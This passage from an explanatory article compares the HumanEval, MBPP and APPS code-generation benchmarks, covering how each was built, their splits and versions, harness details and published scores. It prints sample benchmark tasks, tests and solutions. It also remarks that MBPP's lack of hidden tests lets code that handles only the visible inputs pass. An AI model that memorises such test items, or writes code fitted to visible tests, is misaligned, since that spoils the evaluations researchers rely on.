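OpenAI's general-purpose GPT models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems. GPT-Neo and GPT-J scored well above zero because their training text included 8% GitHub code. Codex, which had trained on far more code, matched GPT-J with about a twentieth of the parameters. Chen and colleagues expected Codex to benefit from starting as a GPT model that already handled English well, but this only made training faster and didn't improve the final result over starting from scratch. They suggest that the code dataset may have been so large that the head start no longer mattered.

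The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for two of these results, 11.4% for GPT-J's pass@1 and 70.2% for Codex's pass@100. The second difference amounts to three or four tasks. An appendix describes HumanEval as having 158 problems, so the abstract may contain results from an earlier version of the benchmark, but this is a guess.

Chen and colleagues thought that a strong student who had finished an introductory computer science course would solve more of the tasks than Codex, but they reported no human score. Models improved quickly, and in 2023 Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 88.4% of the tasks when it wrote one program for each.

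### Codex-S and the value of matching the format

Chen and colleagues created Codex-S because they suspected that ordinary GitHub code prepared models poorly for HumanEval. Besides standalone functions, that code contains classes, configuration files, scripts and data files. They therefore used two sources to build a training set of functions with descriptions and correct solutions.

The first source was websites for programming contests and interview practice, which supplied 10,000 problems. These sites often keep their tests secret, so Chen and colleagues made tests from the examples in the problem descriptions, or submitted wrong solutions to get the sites to reveal more test cases. The second source was open-source projects that run their own tests automatically whenever someone changes the code. They ran those tests and recorded the inputs and outputs of every function that was called,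 which could then serve as unit tests. This produced about 40,000 more problems, which mostly required following instructions carefully and little knowledge of algorithms.

Some descriptions were too vague for anyone to write the intended function. To remove them, Chen and colleagues had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and discarded any problem for which no attempt passed. This also removed problems that were clear but too hard, so Codex-S trained only on problems that Codex had solved at least once.

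The extra training raised the largest model's pass@1 by almost a third. Across all model sizes, the average gain was 6.5 percentage points for pass@1 and 15.1 for pass@100. The extra training used under 10 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion for Codex itself. A model can thus gain a lot on HumanEval because its training looks more like the test. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the format alone, because the new training set also had only solutions that passed their tests, and its interview problems were probably similar in content to some of HumanEval's.

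### Longer descriptions

HumanEval's tasks differ in so many ways that researchers can't tell from them why a model fails. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment that varied only the length of the description. They wrote 13 string operations that each take one line of Python, such as converting the string to lower case, replacing its spaces with exclamation points or reversing the order of its words. They then joined several operations into a single description and asked Codex for a function that carried them all out in order.

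With each added operation, the pass rate fell by a factor of roughly two to three. At that rate, four more operations would reduce it to between a sixteenth and an eighty-first of its original value. Codex would show this pattern if it had a one-in-two or one-in-three chance of getting each added operation right. Chen and colleagues point out that, unlike Codex, a programmer who can chain two such operations should be able to chain any number.

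Ambiguous descriptions may have caused some of the failures. One operation is to remove every third character, which most people would take to mean the third, the sixth and so on, but the reference code removes the first, the fourth and the seventh. Longer chains are more likely to include an ambiguous step, but this effect is probably too small to explain the fall in pass rate. Even if Codex had misread five of the 13 operations every time, the pass rate would have fallen by a factor of only about 1.6 per step, assuming all operations were equally likely to appear.

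Codex also made mistakes in matching operations to variables. One prompt described a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and then returns the product of x, y, z and w. Codex correctly computed y + 3 and x − 4, but it left w unchanged and returned z times w, without using either computed value.

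## MBPP: short functions from one sentence and three tests

Google had an internal pool of crowdworkers who knew basic Python write the MBPP tasks. For each task, a worker filled in three cells of an online notebook with a description, a function that solved the task and at least three `assert` statements. Under the instructions, which Austin and colleagues print in an appendix, the description had to be clear enough for a person to write the program without asking questions. The function had to return its result instead of printing it, so that software could check it. Tests of edge cases were welcome but optional.

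The workers could also help one another and use internet references. They produced 974 tasks, about six times as many as in HumanEval, but not all of them were new. *MHPP* reports that many of the test tasks also appear on public websites such as GeeksforGeeks, which has programming tutorials and exercises.

### A task as the model sees it

Here is one task, without the lines that tell the model that it is an expert Python programmer and that its code should pass the tests:

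```
Write a function to find the smallest missing element in a sorted array.

assert smallest_missing([0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6], 0, 6) == 7
assert smallest_missing([0, 1, 2, 6, 9, 11, 15], 0, 6) == 3
assert smallest_missing([1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 11, 15], 0, 7) == 0
```

The harness grades the program with the same three tests, so MBPP has no hidden tests. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a thesis that uses both MBPP and APPS, points this out as a difference between them.

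The model needs the tests because the sentence leaves a lot out. It doesn't give the function's name, and the harness would fail a correct function with any other name. It also doesn't mention the second and third arguments, which seem to be the positions of the first and last elements. The third test shows that the count starts from 0, since the list starts at 1 and the expected answer is 0. Austin and colleagues' largest model wrote this program, which passes:

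```python
def smallest_missing(arr, n, m):
    smallest = min(n, m)
    for i in range(n, m + 1):
        if arr[i] <= smallest:
            smallest += 1
    return smallest
```

It would give a wrong answer for a list with repeated numbers, such as [0, 0, 2], but none of the tests contains one.

In the main experiments, the prompt included three solved tasks as examples before the new one. GitVerse's *Mostly Basic Python Problems Dataset*, a copy of Google's instructions for using the benchmark, lists them as tasks 2, 3 and 4. A marker before and after each solution shows the model where a program should start and stop. EvalScope's *MBPP*, a documentation page for a newer evaluation tool, has the same three examples. They take up most of the prompt, which averages about 1,900 characters.

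### What the tasks ask for

Austin and colleagues tagged a random sample of 100 tasks by topic, and a task could have several tags. Of these tasks, 58% were mathematical, such as calculating the volume of a sphere, 43% involved lists, 19% involved strings, 9% were about integer sequences, and 2% centred on other data structures. With a sample of this size, the larger percentages could be off by almost ten points. *MHPP* similarly reports that 77% of the test tasks are about mathematics or lists, and that the task descriptions are about 16 words long.

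The reference solutions average 6.8 lines, with a median of 5 and a maximum of 50. This code is more basic than the knowledge some tasks require. One task is to check whether a number is a Woodall number, and another is to find an Eulerian number, but neither task description defines the term.

The largest model did well on single operations, such as removing all the spaces from a string, and on common interview questions. It did badly on specialised mathematics and on tasks that combine several steps. It also tended to solve a more common problem than the one in the prompt. For example, when asked for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, it returned the largest digit. Austin and colleagues call such mistakes "linguistic off-by-one" errors, because a small difference in wording makes a large difference in meaning.

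### Splits and versions

Each task's number determines its intended use. Tasks 1 to 10 are for worked examples, 11 to 510 for testing, 511 to 600 for validation (checking progress during fine-tuning) and 601 to 974 for fine-tuning. The copy on Hugging Face originally put every task in a single "test" set, as stadlerb pointed out in *Missing MBPP splits*. Hugging Face later added the four splits. Anyone who used the old "test" set unchanged would have scored a model on all 974 tasks, including those meant for fine-tuning.

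MBPP also has an edited subset. Austin and colleagues found that some tasks had vague descriptions, unusual function arguments or tests that expected something the description didn't mention. They checked and corrected some of the tasks by hand and discarded others, which left 426 according to the paper, though the released file has 427. The editors removed special conditions, such as a requirement to use a particular Python feature, and made sure that the tests matched the description. Task 2, for example, originally asked for the "similar elements" of two "tuple lists" and expected them in a fixed order. The edited version asks for the "shared elements" of two lists and accepts any order.

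Editing made the tasks easier for the models. On 100 tasks that exist in both forms, the largest model solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited versions. It therefore matters which of these sets a paper means by "MBPP":

| Set | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Original test tasks | 500 |
| Original validation tasks | 90 |
| All edited tasks | 427 |
| Edited test tasks | 257 |
| MBPP+, a later version with more tests per task | 378 |

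Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mostly Basic Python Problems (mbpp)* gives the sizes of the first four sets. Researchers have reported results on most of the five. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses the original split, with 374 tasks for training and 500 for testing. *LightMTP* (2026) reports results on the 90 validation tasks, and *ClarifyGPT* (2023) uses all 427 edited tasks.

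*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) keeps 411 of the 427 edited tasks and divides them at random into 311 for training and 100 for testing. Since 257 of the 427 belong to the original test set, at least 141 of the training tasks must come from that set. The paper's own comparison is fair because its 100 test tasks stay separate from training, but scoring the trained model on the usual 500 test tasks would be unfair.

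*MAD-OPD* (2026) uses MBPP+, whose maintainers removed 21 broken tasks, leaving 378. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) drops another 28 because of faults in the extra tests and reports results on the remaining 350.

The names of the versions can also be misleading. Researchers usually call the edited subset "sanitized", but *CASTILLO* (2025) uses that word for a set of 974 tasks. The prompts may also differ, even within one tool. EvalScope gives a model three worked examples for MBPP by default, but none for MBPP+, according to EvalScope's *MBPP-Plus*. Two MBPP scores are comparable only if they come from the same tasks, task wording, tests and prompt.

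### The results in 2021

Austin and colleagues tested models with between 244 million and 137 billion parameters, which they identify in an abstract on Google's website as versions of LaMDA PT, a general language model. Unlike Codex, these models were not trained on collections of source code files. Their training text included code only on web pages such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites, and these pages made up less than 1% of the text.

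The share of tasks solved by at least one of 80 programs rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the model's parameters, with no sign of levelling off at the largest size. The share of individual programs that passed also rose, but less regularly.

The straight line is only approximate. On the original wording of the 100 tasks, the models with 8, 68 and 137 billion parameters solved 35%, 48% and 63%. A straight line between the smallest and largest models would put the middle one at about 56%. With only 100 tasks, some of that gap could be due to chance.

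Larger models also failed differently. Even the smallest model wrote syntactically valid Python about 80% of the time, but most of its programs had type or syntax errors. For the largest model, more than 63% of failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong answer.

Fine-tuning on 374 tasks raised scores by about 10 percentage points with only 100 small updates to the parameters. So little training probably taught the models little new programming. It may mainly have taught them what an MBPP answer looks like, much as Codex-S benefited from training on standalone functions.

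### The choice of worked examples

The score also depended on which solved tasks the prompt gave as examples before the new task. Austin and colleagues chose several sets of examples at random and ran the largest model with each. It solved about 60% of the test tasks with the best set and far fewer with many others. Short examples that used external libraries worked best. Long ones often led the model to write long, repetitive programs that didn't fit in its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Some failed programs referred to data structures that appeared only in the examples.

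With another set, the model solved 19 tasks that it missed with the best set. With the sets combined, it solved 66.4% of tasks, compared with 59.6% for the best set alone. Some of this increase must come from the extra attempts, because the model wrote another 80 programs per task for each additional set.

The 59.6% is also the paper's headline result, so it describes the model with an unusually good prompt. Austin and colleagues compared the sets on the test tasks themselves. The best score in such a comparison tends to be a little too high, because part of its lead may be luck that wouldn't carry over to new tasks.

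As long as there was at least one example, the number of examples mattered less than which ones were chosen. With three examples, the model solved 58.4% of the tasks, about three percentage points more than with one. With only the function's name and no examples, it solved 43.2%.

### Does plain wording isolate code writing?

In 2021, models did much worse on problems from programming contests than on MBPP. Austin and colleagues conjectured that the style of contest problems caused the gap, because it hides the algorithm needed to solve them, often inside a story. MBPP describes the intended function literally, so they believed it tests more directly whether a model can understand and write code.

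If they were right, rewriting contest problems in plain language should raise scores considerably, as long as the new wording doesn't give away the algorithm. If plain wording made little difference, or if models understood the problems and still failed, that would be evidence against their view.

In *Less is More* (2022), Kuznia, Mishra and colleagues tried this with Codex. They paid people to write two summaries of each of 373 APPS problems, a basic one and a shorter one for experts, leaving out invented characters and background stories. Strict accuracy rose from 30.5% with the original text to 34.8% with the basic summaries and 35.6% with the expert ones. The paper's headline gain of about 8 points counts a problem as solved if either summary worked, which gives Codex two attempts. On the 105 competition problems, Codex solved six with each kind of summary, compared with five using the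 original text. Summaries written by other language models did not help. Wording therefore made some difference on easier problems, but it can't explain why Codex failed almost all of the hard ones.

Li and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they simplified a few contest problems for AlphaCode. On one of them, the share of correct programs from a model with a billion parameters rose from 12% to 55%. But the new description gave away the hard part of the original problem, which was realising that the best answer comes from combining all the numbers with a bitwise AND, an operation that compares numbers bit by bit. The experiment therefore confirms that finding the algorithm was difficult, but not that the story made it difficult.

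For newer models, understanding the problem seems to be a minor obstacle. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had an expert check 22 explanations that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for problems from one contest, and only one got the task itself seriously wrong. They also gave 19 models the official explanation of the correct algorithm for each of 83 problems, which raised the average pass@1 from 23.2% to 37.7%. Finding the algorithm was therefore an obstacle, but even with the explanation the models failed more than 60% of the problems on average. Coding the solutions to hard contest problems is also difficult, and wording the problems more plainly would not make it easier.

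In *StoryCoder*, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) rewrote programming tasks as stories, which raised the average pass@10 of eight open models on Codeforces problems from 19.0% to 28.6%. However, the stories may have contained hints, because the model that wrote them first chose a type of algorithm for each task. That model was also stronger than most of the models tested. When open models wrote the stories, the gains were about half as large.

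In *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) found that story-style wording had no consistent effect on how often models solved existing problems. Models solved story-style problems less often than others on the contest site AtCoder, but more often on the interview-practice site LeetCode. Differences in length may explain some of this.

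MBPP doesn't fully separate understanding the task from writing the code either. One task asks for a function that counts the most common words in a dictionary, and only the tests show that it should return the top four in descending order. The largest model got this wrong until a person told it to sort the words and return four. In an experiment by Austin and colleagues on 50 of the edited tasks, people gave the model one-sentence hints. The share of tasks solved rose from 30% to 55% after one hint and to over 65% after four. Some hints corrected bugs instead of explaining the task, and every hint gave the model another attempt. But one hint helped more than five attempts without hints, so extra attempts alone don't account for the gain.

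## APPS: programs for contest and interview problems

Hendrycks and colleagues built APPS from 10,000 existing problems, which they collected from public websites for programming practice and competitions. The sites named in the paper are Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces, with CodeChef, HackerRank and LeetCode added in an appendix.

The problem statements average 293 words, compared with about 16 for MBPP's test tasks. The dataset also has 131,777 tests and 232,421 human solutions, or about 23 solutions per problem. The average solution is 18 lines long.

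### Building the dataset

Students on the team gathered the problems from late 2020 to early 2021 and spent six months refining them. Because each site lays out its pages differently, they wrote a separate parser for each one to extract the problem text from the HTML and keep its lists, sections and formulas intact. Where a formula was an image, they used MathPix to convert it to LaTeX, a text notation for mathematics. They dropped problems that relied on a picture and checked by hand that the extracted text matched the websites.

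They also removed duplicates and near-duplicates. They turned each problem into a list of numbers, with high values for words that are frequent in that problem but rare in the others. They then compressed these lists and measured the angle between each pair. Problems that share many distinctive words have a small angle between them, which marks them as likely copies. This method works well for copies with small changes in wording, but it could easily miss a match if two sites told the same problem through different stories.

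APPS has 5,000 training problems and 5,000 test problems. The team chose the split to put as many test cases as possible in the test half, which averages 21.2 per problem. The training half averages only about five, and some of its problems have none. *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation* (2025) had to exclude those problems. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report a much higher average of 80 test cases per problem for a random sample of 500 problems from the test half. It is unclear why the two averages for the test half differ so much.

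### Three levels and one average

Each site rates difficulty on its own scale, so Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the problems into three levels. Most programmers with one or two years of experience should be able to solve the introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string. Interview problems resemble questions from technical job interviews and may involve trees or graphs. Competition problems are at the level of the hardest school and university contests, including the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI).

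| Level | Kattis difficulty | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | below 3 | 2,639 | 1,000 |
| Interview | 3 to 5 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Competition | above 5 | 361 | 1,000 |

The paper gives cut-offs only for Kattis, as an example, so it is hard to check whether an interview problem from AtCoder is about as difficult as one from Kattis.

Interview problems make up three fifths of the test half, so they dominate any average over all 5,000 problems:

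overall = 0.2 × introductory + 0.6 × interview + 0.2 × competition

GPT-Neo's strict accuracy was 3.90%, 0.57% and 0% on the three levels, and 1.12% overall. Counting the levels equally would give 1.49%, which is a third higher. Some researchers do count them equally. *LogitsCoder* (2026), for example, takes 100 problems from each level, so an average over its sample isn't comparable with one over the full test half. Others report a single level. Inspect Evals' version of APPS runs only interview problems by default.

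### Two formats

Some of the websites ask for a function and others for a whole program, and APPS keeps both formats. The prompt contains the problem text, any starter code and a line specifying which format to use.

In the call-based format, the tests call a function and check what it returns. One such problem describes a square room with mirrors on its walls and receptors, numbered 0, 1 and 2, in three of its corners. A laser ray leaves the fourth corner, and the function has to return the number of the receptor that the ray reaches first. The starter code is:

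```python
class Solution:
    def mirrorReflection(self, p: int, q: int) -> int:
```

Here p is the length of a wall, and q gives the position where the ray first hits the opposite wall. For p = 2 and q = 1, the function should return 2. APPS requires the model to copy the starter code into its answer, whereas in HumanEval the model continues the function begun in the prompt. Fine-tuned models easily learned to copy the code.

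In the standard-input format, the tests feed text to a whole program and check what it prints. A problem that Inspect Evals uses as its sample calls a year lucky if at most one of its digits is not zero. The program reads the current year and prints how long people must wait for the next lucky one. For 201 the answer is 99, because the next lucky year is 300. This program solves it:

```python
n = input()
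unit = 10 ** (len(n) - 1)
print((int(n) // unit + 1) * unit - int(n))
```

Each website has its own judging system, so Hendrycks and colleagues converted the tests to a common form and built one harness that combines the functions of several judges. In their published code, the harness puts a block of common imports in front of the model's program, so a program that uses the `math` library without importing it still runs. If the test data name a function, the harness calls it. Otherwise it wraps the whole program in a function, supplies the test input in place of keyboard input and captures the printed text.

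The harness fails a program that prints extra words, such as "Answer: 99" instead of "99". But it ignores blank lines and surrounding spaces, and it accepts decimal numbers that are nearly equal. If the outputs still don't match, it compares them again, ignoring the order of the lines and of the words within each line. So a program that prints "3 2 1" passes when the expected output is "1 2 3". This is reasonable for a problem that accepts any order, but not for one that asks for a sorted list.

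### What a contest problem adds

Unlike most HumanEval and MBPP tasks, contest problems often state only what the answer must satisfy, and the contestant has to find a method. One APPS problem gives two integers, n (up to 1,000) and m (up to 10), and asks for the number of pairs of arrays a and b such that:

- both arrays have m elements, each between 1 and n
- a never decreases and b never increases
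- no element of a is larger than the element of b in the same position.

Because the number can be huge, the program has to print its remainder after division by 10⁹ + 7.

A program that tries every pair of arrays is easy to write, but it would never finish on the largest inputs, which have 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, pairs. A faster solution uses the fact that a is largest at its end and b is smallest at its end, so the third condition holds everywhere if the last element of a is no larger than the last element of b. Writing a forwards and then b backwards therefore gives a single list of 2m numbers that never decreases, and cutting any such list in the middle gives a valid pair. By a standard formula, there are C(n + 2m − 1, 2m) of these lists. For n = 2 and m = 2, this is C(5, 4) = 5.

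```python
from math import comb
n, m = map(int, input().split())
print(comb(n + 2*m - 1, 2*m) % (10**9 + 7))
```

The finished program is shorter than many MBPP solutions. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the formula, which isn't in the problem text. The program must also read both numbers from one line and print only the remainder.

The largest GPT-2 model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had learned only the second part. Its program for this problem reads the input correctly, prepares tables of factorials as an experienced contestant might, and prints one number. But it multiplies the wrong quantities and prints 0 whenever n is larger than m, and it passed none of the tests.

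A program can follow the method given in a problem and still be too slow. *Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an APPS problem with two numbers, a and b. The program must subtract 2b from a while a is at least 2b, and subtract 2a from b while b is at least 2a. It stops when neither rule applies or when one of the numbers is zero. Qwen3-Coder, a recent model, wrote code that performs the subtractions one by one, and the code exceeded the time limit. If a were 10¹⁸ and b were 1, it would need 5 × 10¹⁷ subtractions, whereas a single remainder operation gives the same result.

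Li, Zhang and colleagues present this failure as a misunderstanding of the task. Their method, REA-Coder, questions the model about the problem and adds explanations where its answers are wrong. However, the problem describes repeated subtraction, so the model failed at least partly because it did not look for a faster method. The text REA-Coder added included advice to use the Euclidean algorithm, which gives away the main idea.

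The time limit depends on the harness, so a slow program can fail in one and pass in another. Ouyang and colleagues say the dataset doesn't specify a limit, and they chose 3 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues' code allows 4 seconds per test and about 10 seconds for all of a problem's tests together, while Inspect Evals stops a program after 120 seconds.

### The first results

GPT-Neo did best in the original comparison but still solved only 56 of the 5,000 test problems:

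| Model | Introductory (of 1,000) | Interview (of 3,000) | Competition (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-2 0.1B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 13 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 39 | 17 | 0 |

GPT-3 was by far the largest model but solved only three problems. Unlike GPT-Neo and the other models in the comparison, it had not trained on APPS. Codex had not trained on APPS either, but it did somewhat better than GPT-Neo on introductory problems.

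Hendrycks and colleagues print the one interview problem that GPT-3 solved. Two players, Mahmoud and Ehab, take turns subtracting a positive whole number from n, without going below zero. Mahmoud moves first and may subtract only even numbers, while Ehab may subtract only odd ones. A player who can't move loses. If n is even, Mahmoud subtracts all of it and wins. If n is odd, either he can't move or he leaves an odd number, which Ehab subtracts to win. The program only has to check whether n is even and print the winner's name. Working this out takes some reasoning, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that GPT-3 may have memorised the solution or made a lucky guess. A guess is quite plausible, since there are only two possible outputs and the problem repeatedly uses the words "even" and "odd".

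Many programs failed because of syntax errors. On introductory problems, about 59% of GPT-3's programs had them, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's. A typical GPT-3 mistake was to leave out the indentation after an `if`, which makes otherwise sensible Python invalid. After training on GitHub code and APPS, even the smallest GPT-2 model, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, made fewer syntax errors than GPT-3. The difference therefore seems to come from training on code more than from larger or newer models. This is a narrower conclusion than the one Hendrycks and colleagues give in their abstract, that syntax errors are "decreasing exponentially as models improve".

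### How researchers use APPS now

APPS is still used as a test partly because it is harder than HumanEval and MBPP. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) omits HumanEval and MBPP because current models solve nearly all of their tasks. It uses APPS alongside LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new contest problems. *ARIADNE* (2026) also uses both APPS and LiveCodeBench, and describes APPS as widely adopted.

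Few of these papers run the whole test half. *R²PO* (2026) lists all 5,000 problems as its evaluation set, but the test-and-repair paper and Li, Zhang and colleagues each use 300, in the original mix of difficulty levels. Keeping that mix preserves each level's usual weight in the average, although the smaller sample makes the score less precise. *BeSpec* (2026) scores its programs a second time with APPS-Eval, which adds over 100 hidden tests to each problem.

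Unlike HumanEval, APPS has a training half, whose unit tests can automatically supply the reward for reinforcement learning. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026) trains a model with 6.7 billion parameters this way on APPS+, a curated version of the dataset, with 16 attempts per problem. It uses APPS only for training and tests the model on HumanEval and MBPP.

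Models are sometimes trained on part of the test half too. *SpecCoder* (2026) trains on all 5,000 training problems and another 3,000 from the test half, then evaluates on 500 test problems. This is a fair test only if the 500 come from the remaining 2,000. A random sample from the whole test half would include about 300 problems from the training data. The usual score on all 5,000 test problems would no longer be meaningful for that model.

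### Recent scores

The same model can get very different scores on APPS. Inspect Evals reports that GPT-4-0613, a 2023 model, scored 58% on introductory problems, 30% on interview problems and 16% on competition problems with one worked example in the prompt. It used 50 problems per level, so the interview score has a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 43%. In an earlier paper on how to safely use models that may be untrustworthy, Greenblatt and colleagues reported 54% for the same model on interview problems. Inspect Evals attributes the gap to the more elaborate software that Greenblatt and colleagues built around the model.

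*SEMAG* (2026) shows how much such software can add. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a plain prompt solved 13% of competition problems. The paper's method, in which several agents work on the program, had a pass@1 of 89.4% on introductory problems, 80.4% on interview problems and 32.6% on competition problems. These scores would average 72.6% if weighted by each level's share of the full test half. Counting the levels equally would lower the average to 67.5%, although it raised GPT-Neo's.

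A rival method, LPW, scored 34.8% on competition problems, slightly higher than SEMAG. The interview and competition percentages in the paper all fit a sample of 46 problems per level. If that was the sample size, LPW's lead is one problem.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the newer models DeepSeek-v3.2, Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. They report that clarifying the problem before the model writes code improved on a plain prompt by 210% on APPS. If this is a relative gain, at least one of the four models must have solved less than a third of the 300 problems with a plain prompt, since no score can exceed 100%. APPS would then be far from saturated for that model in that set-up.

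None of these scores shows what the strongest systems can do on contest problems. Hendrycks and colleagues used the IOI, among other contests, to describe the competition level. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that an AI system called Ultra-CC scored 535.4 points at the 2026 IOI, where the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system worked live, under the same time limits and internet restrictions as the contestants.

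## One task in three formats

HumanEval's task 121, the sum of the odd elements in even positions, could have appeared in any of the three benchmarks. In HumanEval it is the beginning of a function, shortened here:

```python
def solution(lst):
    """Return the sum of the odd elements in even positions.

    solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) ==> 12
    """
```

An MBPP worker might have written a sentence and three asserts:

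```
Write a function to sum the odd elements in even positions.

assert sum_odd([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12
assert sum_odd([3, 3, 3, 3, 3]) == 9
assert sum_odd([30, 13, 24, 321]) == 0
```

As an APPS problem from a contest site, it might look like this:

```
A street has n houses, numbered from 0, and house i has a_i
residents. A postman visits every even-numbered house. Print
the total number of people living in the houses he visits that
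have an odd number of residents.

Input: n on the first line, the n values a_i on the second.
Output: one integer.

Example input:
4
5 8 7 1
Example output:
12
```

The same expression solves all three: `sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)`. Whether it passes depends on the code around it. A function with the name `solution` that returns this sum passes in HumanEval. It fails in MBPP, because the asserts call `sum_odd` and no function has that name. It also fails in the APPS version, because nothing calls the function and so the program prints nothing. That version needs a whole program:

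```python
n = int(input())
lst = list(map(int, input().split()))
print(sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1))
```

A function that contained this `print` line and returned nothing would fail in HumanEval and MBPP. It would print 12 but return `None`, Python's empty value, which is not equal to 12. A function that returns the text "12" instead of the number also fails in both formats, but a program that prints the text passes in APPS, because printing the text and printing the number give the same output.

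Fetanat measured how much the function's name alone can affect results. The model Qwen-2.5-7B solved 32 of 257 MBPP tasks (12.45%) in up to 128 attempts each when the prompts did not give the name. In a separate run with the names supplied, it solved 204 (79.38%).

The three benchmarks differ in these ways:

| | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written at OpenAI | Written by Google's crowdworkers | Collected from coding websites |
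| Number of tasks | 164 | 974 (500 for testing) | 10,000 (5,000 for testing) |
| Average length of description | About 450 characters, with code and examples | About 16 words, plus the asserts | 293 words |
| What the model writes | The rest of a function | A whole function | A whole program, or a function that fits the starter code |
| Tests per task | 7.7 on average | 3 | 21.2 on average in the test half |
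| Visible tests | Examples in nearly every prompt | All three | Examples in most problem texts |
| Hidden tests | Yes, though some repeat the examples | None | Yes |
| Time limit | Set by the harness (4 seconds by default in EvalScope) | Set by the harness | Set by the harness (4 seconds per test in the original code) |
| Training split | None | 374 tasks | 5,000 problems |

EvalScope gives an average prompt length of 610 characters for HumanEval, but about 160 of those belong to an instruction that it adds.

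### What visible tests tell the model

Visible tests show a model the function's name, the number and order of its arguments, and the type of result it should return. They can also resolve ambiguity in the description, as the answer 12 does in the example. Because MBPP has no hidden tests, a model could pass by writing code that handles only the three inputs in the prompt.

The benchmarks also present their examples differently. Austin and colleagues point out that the examples in HumanEval vary in number and layout, much as they do in programmers' docstrings, while MBPP always uses asserts. In APPS the examples are part of the problem text. Li and colleagues had to write code to extract them for AlphaCode. They found that some problems have two, one or no examples instead of the usual three.

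Austin and colleagues tested how much the asserts help by showing their largest model fewer of them:

| Asserts in the prompt | None, only the function's name | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved by any of 80 programs | 43.2% | 55.2% | 59.0% | 58.4% |
| Share of programs that passed | 10.2% | 15.3% | 15.1% | 16.8% |

The paper's table labels the asserts "prompt examples". That term could also mean solved tasks placed before the new one, and the figures above use that meaning, but the surrounding text shows that they are asserts.

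The first assert raised the share of tasks solved by 12 percentage points, and the other two added 3.2 points. Austin and colleagues describe the second gain as three extra problems, but 3.2% of 500 tasks is 16. They conclude that the model mostly did not use the asserts to reason about what the function should do. If it had, the second and third asserts should have helped more, because a single example usually leaves several possible meanings open.

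The first assert probably helped mainly by showing the function's signature. The model already had the function's name, but an assert also shows what arguments the function takes and what kind of value it returns. Further asserts usually repeat this information. The experiment can't rule out that the first assert also clarified the meaning of some tasks.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the model could learn something from examples. Austin and colleagues had it predict a function's output for a new input. It was right 17.6% of the time when given only the description, and 27.2% when given only two asserts with other inputs. Some of this gain may again have come from the asserts showing the form of the answer, such as a number, a list or `True`.

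### MBUPP: testing the description alone

In *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues at Microsoft criticise MBPP for relying on its tests to convey the signature. They argue that people who ask for a function in plain English usually don't care about its exact signature. They adapted MBPP into a benchmark, MBUPP, which gives the model only a description. The harness accepts any function name, and each task has several sets of asserts, each written for a different reasonable signature. A program passes if it satisfies every assert in at least one set.

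One task is to convert a binary number to decimal. A model might write:

```python
def bin_to_dec(b):
    return int(b, 2)
```

This works if the input is the text "100" but not the number 100, which MBPP's assert supplies. The description allows either, so MBUPP has a set of asserts for each. Other sets allow arguments in a different order, or a function that picks the matching items out of a list instead of returning `True` or `False` for one item.

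Uniyal and colleagues found these variations by generating programs with a language model and inspecting the ones that failed. When a program did what the description asked but had a different signature, they added a set of asserts for that signature and looked for other tasks with the same problem. They also rewrote the descriptions, removing requirements that the tests did not check, such as "using regex".

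They then gave five models the descriptions alone and counted a task as solved if any of 25 programs passed:

| Model | Original wording and tests | Original wording, more sets of tests | MBUPP (new wording and more sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 90% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 86% | 88% |
| Phi | 58% | 80% | 84% |
| Mistral | 50% | 66% | 62% |

With the original wording, about half of the failures became passes when extra sets of asserts let the harness accept other signatures. This is stronger evidence that the signature matters than the experiment with one to three asserts, because it tests the effect of the signature directly.

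The size of the effect is less certain. At least some of the programs used to find new signatures came from GPT-4, so the extra sets may fit programs written by the GPT models better than those written by Phi or Mistral. More sets also give an incorrect program more chances to pass. All the scores are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests a sample of only 50 tasks.

Uniyal and colleagues also describe the opposite approach, a version called MBOPP in which the description includes every detail of the signature, for example that the program must return a tuple. The program must then pass the original tests.

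### Sparse and redundant prompts

A contest problem usually gives the same information more than once, in the story, the input limits, the format instructions and the examples. A HumanEval prompt has much less repetition. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, tested whether having less repetition makes models more sensitive to flaws in the description. They compared HumanEval with 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, three of the sites that supplied problems for APPS.

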